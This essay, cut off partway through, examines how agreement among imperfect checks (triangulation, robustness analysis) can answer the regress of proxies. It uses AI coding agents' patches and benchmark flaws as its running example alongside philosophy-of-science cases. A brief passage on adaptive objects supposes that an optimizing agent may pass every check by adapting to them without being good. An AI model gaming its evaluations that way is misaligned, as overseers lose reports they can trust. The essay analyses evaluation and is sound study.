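# Triangulation and robustness analysis as an answer to the regress of proxies

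## The regress of proxies and the proposed answer

Triangulation means using several methods to determine the same thing and comparing their results. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt (1981) called a result "robust" when several at least partly independent means of detecting, deriving or measuring it agree. (Machine-learning researchers use the word differently, for a model that still works when its inputs are disturbed.) Wimsatt credited the psychologist Donald Campbell with doing more than anyone else to develop the idea.

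Triangulation matters most where nobody has the ground truth, meaning either the fact that a check should reveal or a record of that fact that people trust without further checking. A check here is any procedure that returns a verdict or score on whether a wanted property is present, such as a test suite, a review, an instrument reading or an audit. Most checks work through a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the property but can fail to track it. The regress of proxies arises because, without the ground truth, one can validate a proxy only against another proxy, which needs validating in turn.

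### A coding agent and the checks on it

Software written by AI coding agents is a useful case because researchers have measured several steps of the regress. A coding agent uses a language model to edit a project's code, for instance to fix a bug, and submits the change as a patch for the project to merge. The easiest way to check a patch is to run unit tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, scores agents this way on real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Once the tests exist, scoring a patch takes computer time but no human attention.

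The projects wanted fixes that their maintainers would accept, and passing the tests is an imperfect proxy for that. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR paid four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 agent-written patches, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Some complaints were about style, but others were that the patch did not fix the issue or that it broke other code. Review is therefore closer to what the projects want, but it requires paying experts for their time and is also fallible. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches that METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had already merged.

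Reviewers can also examine the tests themselves. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as a cleaner benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later re-examined 138 of the 500, chosen because an OpenAI model kept failing them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI advised developers to move to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice after auditing that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of its tasks were broken. That figure is a compromise between two fallible counts.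 A pipeline of AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of engineers marked 249.

A merge is a reviewer's verdict, which a later audit can test by running the software. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, re-ran 30 merged agent patches that claimed to make a program faster. By the researchers' criterion, eighteen delivered the claimed speedup, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that no test covered. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) similarly concluded from 1,210 merged bug fixes that merging was not a reliable sign of code quality. But it measured quality by the output of SonarQube, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, and that output is another proxy.

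An audit can also follow code for months to see how soon somebody has to change it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tracked 854,139 lines for at least five months. They varied nine defensible measurement choices, such as what counts as a modification and whether to treat lines from the same project as independent. The result for Devin, an autonomous agent, depended on these choices. Across projects, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 did so once the analysis allowed for the tendency of lines in one project to change together. Even a settled survival rate would not show whether code lasted because it was good or because people were afraid to change it.

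The audit depends on judgments about what counts as performing well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that researchers have treated several kinds of score as interchangeable measures of one "success", although an agent's work has separable qualities: whether it handled the task, whether it respected the policy it was under, and whether it was right to commit to an action. People who know the work have to argue out how much each quality matters, and the standard they write down again only approximates what the users need.

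### The argument and three ways out

Stated generally, the regress runs as follows.

1. A check's verdict justifies confidence only if there is reason to think that the check tracks the wanted property.
2. Such a reason comes from comparing the check's verdicts with the results of some other procedure.
3. The other procedure is itself a check, and its results can also come apart from the property.
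4. So the comparison justifies confidence only if there is reason to trust the other procedure, and step 2 applies to that procedure as well.

Step 2 is the step to challenge. People often trust an instrument because they understand how it works, without having compared it with anything. But that understanding also needs support. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal 2013) gives the example of mass. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, and judging whether a method is reliable requires a theory of mass. The regress therefore continues in the theory used to understand the instrument.

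The regress of proxies has the same structure as an ancient sceptical argument that every reason needs a further reason. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher, recorded the argument, and scholars trace it to an earlier, obscure figure called Agrippa. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) sets out the three options it leaves: the chain of reasons stops somewhere, goes on for ever, or returns to where it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* presents the main modern theories of justification as responses to this argument.

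Foundationalists stop the chain at something that needs no further support. The simplest way to do this with checks is to define success as passing one of them. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed this for physical quantities in 1927, under the name of operationalism. Length, for example, would simply be whatever a certain procedure with rigid rods yields. An awkward consequence, as Tal notes, is that rulers and timed light pulses would then measure two different quantities. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell 2011, first published in 1976) describes contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and who taught the children the answers to items on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. Most people thought teaching the answers was a scandal, which they would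 hardly have done if they had meant only the test score by education.

Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons. The position attracted appreciable interest only in the early twenty-first century, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, and its defenders argue that endless chains are less troublesome than they look. But it gives little help to a maintainer who must accept or refuse a patch this week. Even with five months of follow-up, the version of the agent under study may be replaced before the results are in.

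Coherentists let beliefs support one another. Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain that coherentists apply justification first to a whole system of beliefs, and to single beliefs only as members of it, though textbooks often describe coherentism as reasoning in a circle. Campbell illustrates the idea with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make the shorter of two lines look longer. Someone who measures the lines with a ruler soon gives up the first impression, because many other perceptions together overrule it. Those perceptions are fallible too, and the measurement also assumes that the ruler kept its length on the way from one line to the other.

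The standard worry about coherence is that mistaken beliefs can fit together too. If a test suite and a reviewer's checklist both come from the same misreading of what users want, they will agree, but their agreement will not be evidence that either is right. Anyone who answers the regress by appealing to coherence has to say what sort of mutual support counts as evidence.

### Campbell's remedy

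In a 1969 essay that Wimsatt quotes at length, Campbell wrote of psychologists' tests that "we have no 'criterion' to check them against", only other measures that are themselves invalid. Campbell proposed measuring each theoretical quantity in two or more ways whose theoretically irrelevant components are as independent of each other as possible. This multiple operationalism, as Campbell called it, contrasts with Bridgman's definitional operationalism, in which a second procedure for the same quantity is a contradiction in terms because the first already defines it. A second procedure is helpful if every procedure is only an imperfect effect of the quantity.

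The phrase about irrelevant components is the most important part. Campbell's example is the galvanometer, an instrument whose needle moves when an electric current flows. The needle also responds to its own inertia and to friction, so designers make it light, mount it on jewelled bearings and perhaps put the instrument in a shielded room, but some disturbance always remains. A second instrument with the same design would share those disturbances. If an instrument built on another principle, with different disturbances, still gave the same reading as the galvanometer, both would most likely be responding to the current.

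For a coding agent's patches, unit tests are sensitive to details such as a function's name. Reviewers are influenced by reputation, among other things. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of performance patches rose from 31–37% to 70% with the agent's track record in the project. A timed re-run depends on the chosen workload. A bad patch would need to get lucky in a different way to pass each of these checks, so a patch that passes all of them is probably good. But even checks chosen to be as independent as possible can be far from independent. Because its maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves, METR told them that the patches had already passed an automated grader, which may have made them more lenient.

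The survival study gives a small example of what Campbell hoped for. Rahman and colleagues found that code by agents working under a developer's supervision lasted longer than human code, and that their nine choices changed the size of this difference but not its direction. This agreement supports the finding better than any single version of the analysis could, but every version used the same lines from the same projects, so an error in those records would affect them all.

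Economists who measure things like trust or policy uncertainty have reached much the same answer. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan 2026) describes how a broad pattern of relationships validates a measure of something unobservable, where no single variable could. In their lecture slides, *Construct Validity* (2026), Dell and Rambachan add that "validation cannot recurse forever" and ask researchers to include at least some well-accepted measures that come from a different method. This borrows a little from foundationalism, but researchers need only accept these anchor measures for now, not regard them as beyond question.

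### Odds, error rates and a running example

To see how much a check adds, suppose that 10% of candidate systems are good and that each of three checks passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. The share of bad systems that a check passes is its false-pass rate, here 10%.

It is easiest to work in odds, the probability that a system is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Before any check the odds are 1:9. A result changes them by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is good than if it is bad:

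odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so it raises the odds that a system is good from 1:9 to 1:1. Counting the systems gives the same answer. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good and 900 are bad, and 90 from each group pass, so a system that has passed this fairly good check is as likely to be bad as good. A fail is more informative here, because 10 good systems and 810 bad ones fail, which gives odds of 1:81.

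METR's "roughly half" is the share of passing patches that maintainers would refuse, which is easy to mistake for a false-pass rate. In the example, half of the passing systems are bad even though the false-pass rate is only 10%, because good systems were rare to begin with. A harder problem is that the example stipulates its two error rates, whereas in practice somebody has to estimate them by comparing the check with another check, so the regress affects the arithmetic too. METR made this comparison for the opposite error and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid patches on 1 of 27 issues. Its standard was the judgment of the same maintainers who had accepted only 68% of the merged human patches.

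What three passes are worth depends on how the checks' mistakes relate. Two checks are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether a system is good or bad, the verdict of one says nothing more about the verdict of the other. For bad systems in the example this means

P(second check passes | bad, first check passed) = P(second check passes | bad) = 10%

The condition allows the checks to agree often over the whole pool. Any two decent checks will do so, because both respond to whether the system is good. The condition rules out shared error, which is a mistake that several checks make together because of something they have in common.

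Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The error rates in the example are for systems not built to pass these three checks. The law is a reason to expect more false passes from systems that are built to pass them.

### Objects that adapt

When an object is passive, like an electric current or the length of a line, whether agreement among imperfect checks can justify confidence depends on how good the checks are and how far their errors overlap, neither of which the object affects. Whether agreement can still justify confidence when the object adapts to the checks is a separate question. Dell and Rambachan warn that a measure validated as a passive description may lose its validity once decisions depend on it and people adjust in response.

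In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a zoo visitor sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and concludes that they are zebras. The stripes and the sign are different kinds of evidence, and they agree. But neither is evidence against the possibility that the zoo has disguised some mules, because a competent disguise would produce the same agreement. Checks on an optimizing agent, meaning a system that is selected or trained to score well on checks or that reasons about how to do so, may similarly agree because the agent has adapted to them, even if it lacks the property they are meant to detect.

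Campbell saw the difficulty in human institutions, arguing in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts what it was meant to monitor. Campbell was less sure of the remedy than in 1969. Many commentators, Campbell included, had assumed that using several admittedly imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but Ridgeway, an earlier writer on performance measures, had doubted it.

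## How agreement among imperfect checks supports a conclusion

Philosophers developed most of the theory of triangulation for objects that do not react to being checked, such as molecules, bacteria and fish stocks. Even for these easy cases, they disagree about why agreement among fallible methods counts as evidence and how strong that evidence is.

### Wimsatt's four steps

Wimsatt describes robustness analysis as a procedure with four steps:

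1. Analyse a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for what stays the same across their results.
3. Find out how far the sameness extends and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any relevant failures of it.

Suppose a developer claims that a patch makes a program faster. One tester times the program with and without the patch, another counts the instructions the processor executes, and a third works out from the code how the number of operations grows with input size. All three find an improvement, which completes step 2. In step 3 they try more inputs and find that the improvement holds only above a thousand records. In step 4 they find the reason: the patched program builds an index first, which takes more time than it saves on a small input. The final result is narrower than the developer's claim but much better supported. Discussions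 of triangulation often cover only the first two steps, but much of this result comes from the last two.

Disagreement can also teach people about their instruments. If two instruments respond to the same thing but give different readings, the difference must come from how each one interacts with it. Wimsatt takes an example from Campbell. Engineers sharpen pictures of a planet by combining many images, so that random noise averages out while constant features add up. This procedure erased the moon Deimos from pictures of Mars, since Deimos was never in the same place twice and so looked like noise. The scientists knew Deimos was there and adjusted the program until it showed up. Without that knowledge, they could have taken the disagreement between images as evidence against a real moon.

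### Chains and parallel routes

One way to make a conclusion reliable is to start from a few assumptions that are as certain as possible and reason carefully from them. Wimsatt uses some simple probability to argue that this is a poor strategy for people who make mistakes. Let each operation in an argument, whether choosing an assumption or applying a rule, go wrong with probability p, independently of the others. An argument with m operations succeeds only if all of them do, so the probabilities of success multiply:

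P(a serial argument of m steps succeeds) = (1 − p)^m

Now let there be m separate routes to the same conclusion, each of which fails with probability p. The conclusion loses all its support only if every route fails, so this time the probabilities of failure multiply:

P(all m parallel routes fail) = p^m

With p at 10%, the two formulas give these figures:

| m | A serial argument of m steps succeeds | All m parallel routes fail |
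|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.00000001% |

Taking more care at each step only delays the decline in a serial argument's reliability. With a 1% chance of error at each step, an argument of 100 steps still succeeds only 37% of the time. A chain of reasoning is less reliable than its weakest step whenever the other steps can fail too, so the saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link overstates how reliable such reasoning is. Parallel routes, by contrast, are together more reliable than the best of them.

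Real arguments mix the two structures. A five-step argument with a 10% error rate at each step fails 41% of the time, but three separate arguments of this kind all fail together only 7% of the time. Wimsatt concludes that removing redundant assumptions from a theory can make it less reliable, because the remaining derivations get longer and the alternative ones disappear. Redundancy also limits the damage when an assumption turns out to be false, because the only results that come into doubt are those that depend on it and have no other support.

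The last figure in the table, a one-in-ten-billion chance of joint failure, is not believable because it assumes perfect independence, and ten real methods will nearly always have something in common. The probability that the conclusion is false once every method supports it also depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand, so p^m alone does not give that probability.

### Traits and methods

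Several methods can agree because they all respond to the same thing, which may not be what they are supposed to measure. Campbell and another psychologist, Donald Fiske, worked out a test for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They treat reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Independence is a matter of degree, so reliability and validity lie on a continuum. Running the same test suite twice is near the reliability end, while comparing the suite with a user's experience is nearer the validity end.

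Their test requires at least two traits and at least two methods. In an invented example, reviewers rate a few hundred patches for correctness and readability. Software tools also score both qualities, using a hidden test suite for correctness and a style checker for readability. The table gives the correlation between each pair of scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation.

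| | Reviewers: correctness | Reviewers: readability | Tools: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: readability | 0.40 | | |
| Tools: correctness | **0.60** | 0.15 | |
| Tools: readability | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.30 |

The figures in bold are correlations between measurements of the same trait by different methods. They are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree on one trait. Discriminant validity also requires that the methods do not agree just as well on everything else, so the bold figures should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods (0.15 and 0.20), and preferably also those between different traits measured by the same method (0.40 and 0.30). They exceed both sets. Campbell and Fiske add that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them,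 but testing this requires at least three traits.

If 0.60 and 0.55 stay the same but the four other figures change to 0.80, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.75, the reviewers and the tools still agree on correctness as well as before. But the reviewers' readability ratings now predict the tools' correctness scores slightly better than the reviewers' correctness ratings do, which the two bold figures alone would not show. Perhaps short patches get high marks for everything, from both people and tools, and their agreement mostly reflects length.

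When Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from published research, most looked more like the second case. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of the same classmates' honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had apparently recorded a general impression of each classmate. The parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, but most of their correlations with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness were at least as high, so there was little reason to think the social intelligence test measured anything separate.

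The best results came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, in which the trainees, their teammates and the assessment staff rated 22 personality traits. For assertiveness, the teammates' ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the staff's ratings and 0.46 with the trainees' ratings of themselves. Part of the difference may be because the staff saw the other ratings before making their own.

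Convergence is easier to establish than discrimination. Two clearly distinct methods are enough to show convergence, but a matrix can only distinguish a trait from the other traits it includes, and it always leaves some out. If the methods do not converge, there are three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the supposed trait is really several things.

### The argument from coincidence

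Many philosophers use the same historical case to explain why agreement supports a conclusion. In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (about 18 grams for water). The methods drew on phenomena as different as the jiggling of small grains in a liquid, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet they gave similar values. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wrote that such agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

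The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes. A structure in a microscope image might belong to the specimen, or the instrument might have produced it. Seeing the same structure through different kinds of microscope gives more confidence that it is real, because the microscopes rely on what Hacking called "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". If the structure were not there, each microscope would have to produce the same false image through a different process.

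The argument is stronger for measurements of a quantity than for pass-or-fail verdicts. Two mistaken verdicts on the same bad patch always agree, because the only wrong verdict is a pass. Two mistaken measurements usually differ, and would match only 1% of the time if each were independently and equally likely to land on any of a hundred wrong values. Thirteen similar values for a number that could have come out almost anywhere are therefore much stronger evidence than thirteen passes from checks equally prone to error.

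The philosopher Bas van Fraassen denies that the agreement among Perrin's results shows that the kinetic theory of matter gives a true account of unobservable molecules. Perrin used that theory to calculate his numbers from observations, so their agreement shows that the theory's quantities can be measured consistently by its own standards. Van Fraassen considers this an important achievement, because a theory whose quantities nobody can determine has not earned acceptance. But he thinks the agreement would not require a miracle even if the account of molecules were false.

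A defender can reply that the theory did not force the thirteen values to agree. They could have scattered widely, which would have counted against the theory, so their agreement is evidence for molecules, though not proof. Stegenga and Menon also warn of a "wide gulf" between showing that agreement raises the probability of something and showing that it justifies believing the thing is real. *Robustness and Reality* (Eronen, 2015) takes a middle position: robustness gives a degree of justification for believing that something is real, relative to what a scientific community can detect at the time. Justification by degrees is enough for deciding whether to merge a patch, because that decision does not require philosophical certainty that the patch is good, and nobody disputes that software has observable effects.

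### From 1:9 to 81:1

Probability theory turns the argument from coincidence into a calculation. In the running example, where each check passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the three checks are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

9 × 9 × 9 = 729

odds after three passes = 1:9 × 729 = 81:1

The second pass takes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, and the third takes them to 81:1. The probability that the system is good is then 81/82, or almost 99%.

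Counting systems shows where the 729 comes from. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good, and on average 72.9 of them pass all three checks. Only 0.9 of the 900 bad ones do. Wimsatt's two formulas are both at work here. A bad system gets through only if all three checks fail to catch it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%. A good system gets through only if none of the three makes a mistake about it, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

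(1 − p)^m / p^m = 0.729 / 0.001 = 729

Requiring unanimity therefore rejects 27 of the 100 good systems. It may be better to look at the whole pattern of results. A fail divides the odds by 9 in this example, so two passes and a fail leave them at 1:1, the same as a single pass.

Many weak checks can together provide strong evidence. A check that passes 60% of good systems and 30% of bad ones has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and few people would rely on it alone. But if a system passes ten independent checks of that quality, the odds that it is good are multiplied by 1,024, which is more than the three good checks achieve.

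Stegenga and Menon prove that evidence must accumulate in this way if each item supports the hypothesis and the items are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They add that investigators can rarely know that this condition holds. The result depends heavily on independence. If the three checks always gave the same verdict, the second and third passes would add nothing, and the odds would stay at 1:1.

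### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that probabilistic independence does not explain what makes evidence diverse. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains from the pollen of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water. He first suspected that the motion was peculiar to this pollen, whose grains were unusually large and cylindrical, but the pollen of other plants moved too. To test whether a life force was responsible, he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Perrin concluded that the motion must come from inside the liquid.

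Most of these experiments were far from independent, since two of them might differ only in the kind of particle and share every other possible source of error. Each still added support. According to Schupbach, a new method does this when it can distinguish the favoured explanation of the earlier results from a rival that has not yet been ruled out. This requires that we would expect the same result again if the favoured explanation were true, but a different result if the rival were. Testing powdered rock, for example, could distinguish moving liquid from a life force as the cause of the motion, because a life force would not make rock particles move.

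The previous section mentioned a test suite and a reviewer's checklist that both come from the same misreading of what users want. Imagine that a patch has passed both, and that there are three possible explanations. With probability 50% the patch is good, with probability 30% it is bad but conforms to the misreading, and with probability 20% it is bad and got through by luck. One possible next step is to write more tests from the same description. A good patch will pass them, and so will one that conforms to the misreading, while a lucky one passes half the time. A pass then raises the probability that the patch is good only to

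0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 56%

The alternative is to let some users try the patch. If the lucky patch again passes half the time, but the one that conforms to the misreading now fails, a pass gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0 + 0.1) = 83%

Schupbach proves the general version of this. When a new result eliminates a rival, how much the favoured explanation gains depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it had explained the earlier results, so eliminating a far-fetched rival adds little support. A similar conclusion holds for rivals that could be true together with the favoured explanation, if accepting one removes the need for the other.

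This account is compatible with the calculation of 81:1, but it also covers differences among bad systems, which the calculation leaves out. The running example gives every bad system the same 10% chance of passing each check. Real systems are bad in different ways, and some kinds of badness get past many checks. Once a system has passed several checks, those kinds make up more of the remaining risk, so the next check should be able to detect them. Schupbach's account is limited because an investigator can only target rival explanations that somebody has thought of.

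Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (2026), objects to a premise of the proof, Schupbach's assumption that the new result is almost certain if the favoured explanation is right. Lehtinen argues that a theorist could be so sure only if the thing that varies already seemed irrelevant, in which case there is almost nothing to learn. The objection has some force for mathematical models, which are Lehtinen's main concern, but it seems weaker for checks on a patch. In the example, a good patch is certain to satisfy the users, but there is still plenty to learn from the result because nobody knows whether the patch is good, and the overall chance of a pass is only 60%.

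### The mesosome

Mesosomes are an embarrassing case for believers in triangulation. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron microscopes saw bag-shaped membrane structures inside bacteria. As Stegenga and Menon recount, Fitz-James named them mesosomes in 1960 and suggested that they were organelles, working parts of the cell. Fitz-James had used several techniques to preserve the bacteria, had observed mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, and reported seeing them in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species, and research into their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think the structures were artefacts of sample preparation.

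The philosopher Robert Hudson uses the mesosome episode to question whether scientists rely on robustness at all. On Hudson's reading, scientists trusted the evidence from the method they judged most reliable, rather than the agreement of many methods. Hudson calls this "reliable process reasoning". The philosopher Sylvia Culp reads the same history as a success for robustness. In Culp's account, biologists gave up the mesosome when experiments showed that its appearance depended on how they prepared the sample, so it was not robust. Culp also holds that robustness arguments are compelling only if the techniques do not all interpret their raw data with the same theoretical assumptions.

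Each reading has a weakness. Hudson's leaves open how the scientists knew which method was more reliable, and that question restarts the regress. Culp's defence can be accused of hindsight, because whenever a well-attested thing turns out not to exist, a defender of robustness can say that the methods were not independent after all. The mesosome observations were indeed not independent, since they shared a technique for preparing samples, but that explanation would not have helped a biologist in 1965 who could list half a dozen confirmations.

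Schupbach's question would have been more useful at the time. If the preparation produced the structures, they should appear in the prepared samples under any microscope, so researchers could test this rival explanation by changing the preparation but not by changing the kind of microscope. There were also warning signs in how Fitz-James interpreted results. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen found that Fitz-James treated agreement between methods as support but attributed disagreement to differences in experimental set-up. In Wimsatt's terms, Fitz-James gave failures of agreement a convenient explanation at step 4 without testing it.

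### Models that agree and may all be false

Theorists also look for agreement among models. The population biologist Richard Levins, from whom Wimsatt took the term "robustness", recommended treating one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to a similar result, the result probably does not depend on any particular simplification.

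Philosophers usually discuss this with a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = −γy + δxy

Prey multiply at rate α and predators die at rate γ, while each meeting between the two is bad for the prey and good for the predators. Both populations hold steady when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. Now add a poison that kills both species at a rate ε. It lowers the growth rate of the prey to α − ε and raises the death rate of the predators to γ + ε, so the steady numbers become

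x = (γ + ε)/δ and y = (α − ε)/β

The Volterra principle is the surprising result that poisoning both predators and prey leaves more prey and fewer predators. The model behind it is false in many ways. For example, it assumes that prey cannot hide. But modellers have also derived the principle from versions in which prey can take cover, which suggests that it does not depend on that false assumption.

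Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized this kind of argument in 1993. Levins's models share a biological assumption by design, so they are not independent. They are also all false, since each contains simplifications, and it is not obvious why their agreement should be evidence of truth. Moreover, deriving a result from another model requires no observations of animals. In 2025, Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone added that a statement of what a model implies is a truth of logic, so a perfect reasoner would already know it and could learn nothing from deriving it.

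Wimsatt describes a case that shows the worry is justified. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups over others, not only some individuals. Nearly all the models implied that group selection could matter only in rare circumstances. Then Michael Wade tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade went back to twelve of the models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so partisanship does not explain the pattern. Comparing the models' conclusions could not have revealed the problem, because they agreed, so an experiment was needed.

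Eronen replies that Orzack and Sober's criticism applies to agreement among models, not to agreement among measurements. Perrin's thirteen determinations all involved observing something, as do running a patch, timing it and giving it to users. But a check can involve both measurement and modelling. If two analysts predict a patch's behaviour from the same assumed workload, their agreement is more like that of the twelve models than that of Perrin's methods.

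Lehtinen defends agreement among models directly, but for a more modest conclusion. Modellers are not perfect reasoners, and before they do the derivation they don't know whether the Volterra principle depends on prey being unable to hide. Finding out that it doesn't should make them more confident that the principle follows from the way predators and prey affect each other. Lehtinen accepts that this is not yet empirical support. It becomes relevant to the world when there is evidence for the assumptions the models share, or for other results that follow from those assumptions. Climate models, for example, share an account of how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they reproduce the warming that thermometers have recorded. If their projections depend on the same account, the thermometer records indirectly support the projections too.

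The support may still be small. Lehtinen distinguishes the claim that robustness raises confidence in a result from the claim that it makes that confidence high, and thinks that critics have often attacked the second when only the first is defensible. Eliminating one suspect assumption makes the result more credible, but its credibility may have been low to begin with, and a false assumption that remains in every model could be responsible for the result.

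The distinction also matters for measurements, as the running example shows. Three independent passes multiply the odds by 729, whatever the starting odds. A system that passes all three checks is almost certainly good if one candidate in ten is good. But if only one in a thousand is good, the odds rise from 1:999 to 729:999, and the system is still more likely to be bad than good.

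## What independence means and what its absence costs

The 81:1 odds in the running example depend on the three checks being conditionally independent. People often call two checks independent when they mean something else, such as that the checks use different equipment. Checks can be independent in that sense without being conditionally independent.

### Four meanings of independence

Two checks may work by different causal routes. A timer responds to how long a program runs, while a reviewer responds to how its code reads. Hacking's argument about microscopes relies on this kind of independence. Two checks may also rest on different background assumptions, the kind of independence Culp asks for. If a test suite and a reviewer's checklist are based on the same misreading of what users want, they work by different causal routes but share an assumption. Stegenga and Menon use the term "ontic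 independence" for differences in materials, assumptions or theories.

The other two meanings concern probabilities. Checks are unconditionally independent if, across the whole pool of candidates, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Good checks don't meet this condition. In the running example, each check passes 18% of all candidates but 50% of those that have passed another check. If two conditionally independent checks were uncorrelated across the pool, at least one of them would be unable to distinguish good systems from bad.

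The odds calculation needs conditional independence, among the good systems as well as among the bad ones:

P(both checks pass | good) = P(first passes | good) × P(second passes | good)

P(both checks pass | bad) = P(first passes | bad) × P(second passes | bad)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the product of the two likelihood ratios. The same multiplication gave 729 from three ratios of 9.

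Separate causal routes do not guarantee probabilistic independence, as Stegenga and Menon show with an invented murder. Half of the suspects live in La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% among the others. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and multiplying the likelihood ratios would give 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens because hair color and blood type are statistically dependent within each group of suspects, even though the blood test and the hair examination are unconnected.

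Something similar happens to checks when some bad systems are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 90 of the 900 bad systems have a subtle defect and pass each check 55% of the time, while the other 810 have an obvious defect and pass 5% of the time. The average false-pass rate is still 10%. But even if the checks share no equipment or assumptions and err independently within each group, about 15 bad systems will pass all three, nearly all of them subtle cases, compared with 0.9 in the simple calculation. The odds after three passes are only about 5:1. Schupbach finds the same kind of dependence in the experiments on Brownian motion in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* (2015). Even if the motion did not come from inside the liquid, seeing one kind of pollen move would make it more likely that another kind would.

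Checks can share an assumption without much harm if the assumption is practically certain. Stegenga and Menon argue that two microscopes can both depend on wave optics without being suspect, because wave optics is very unlikely to make both give wrong results. Sharing is a problem when the shared element could be wrong. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could make harmless pneumococcus bacteria virulent, including its chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and its response to enzymes. Critics replied that all six tests used material purified by the same method, and that this material might have contained up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it. Scientists now accept the conclusion, but at the time the six results gave weaker support than six separate lines of evidence would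 have.

### A shared cause and the limit it sets

Reliability engineers meet the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps will seldom break down by chance on the same day, but one flood can stop both. The simplest model of such common-cause failures assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that strikes every component at once, and that the rest occur separately. For k checks with a false-pass rate of q, it gives

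P(all k checks pass a bad system) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^k

The first term is the common cause and the second is coincidence. Take the three checks of the running example, with q = 0.1, and let a tenth of each check's false passes come from a common cause:

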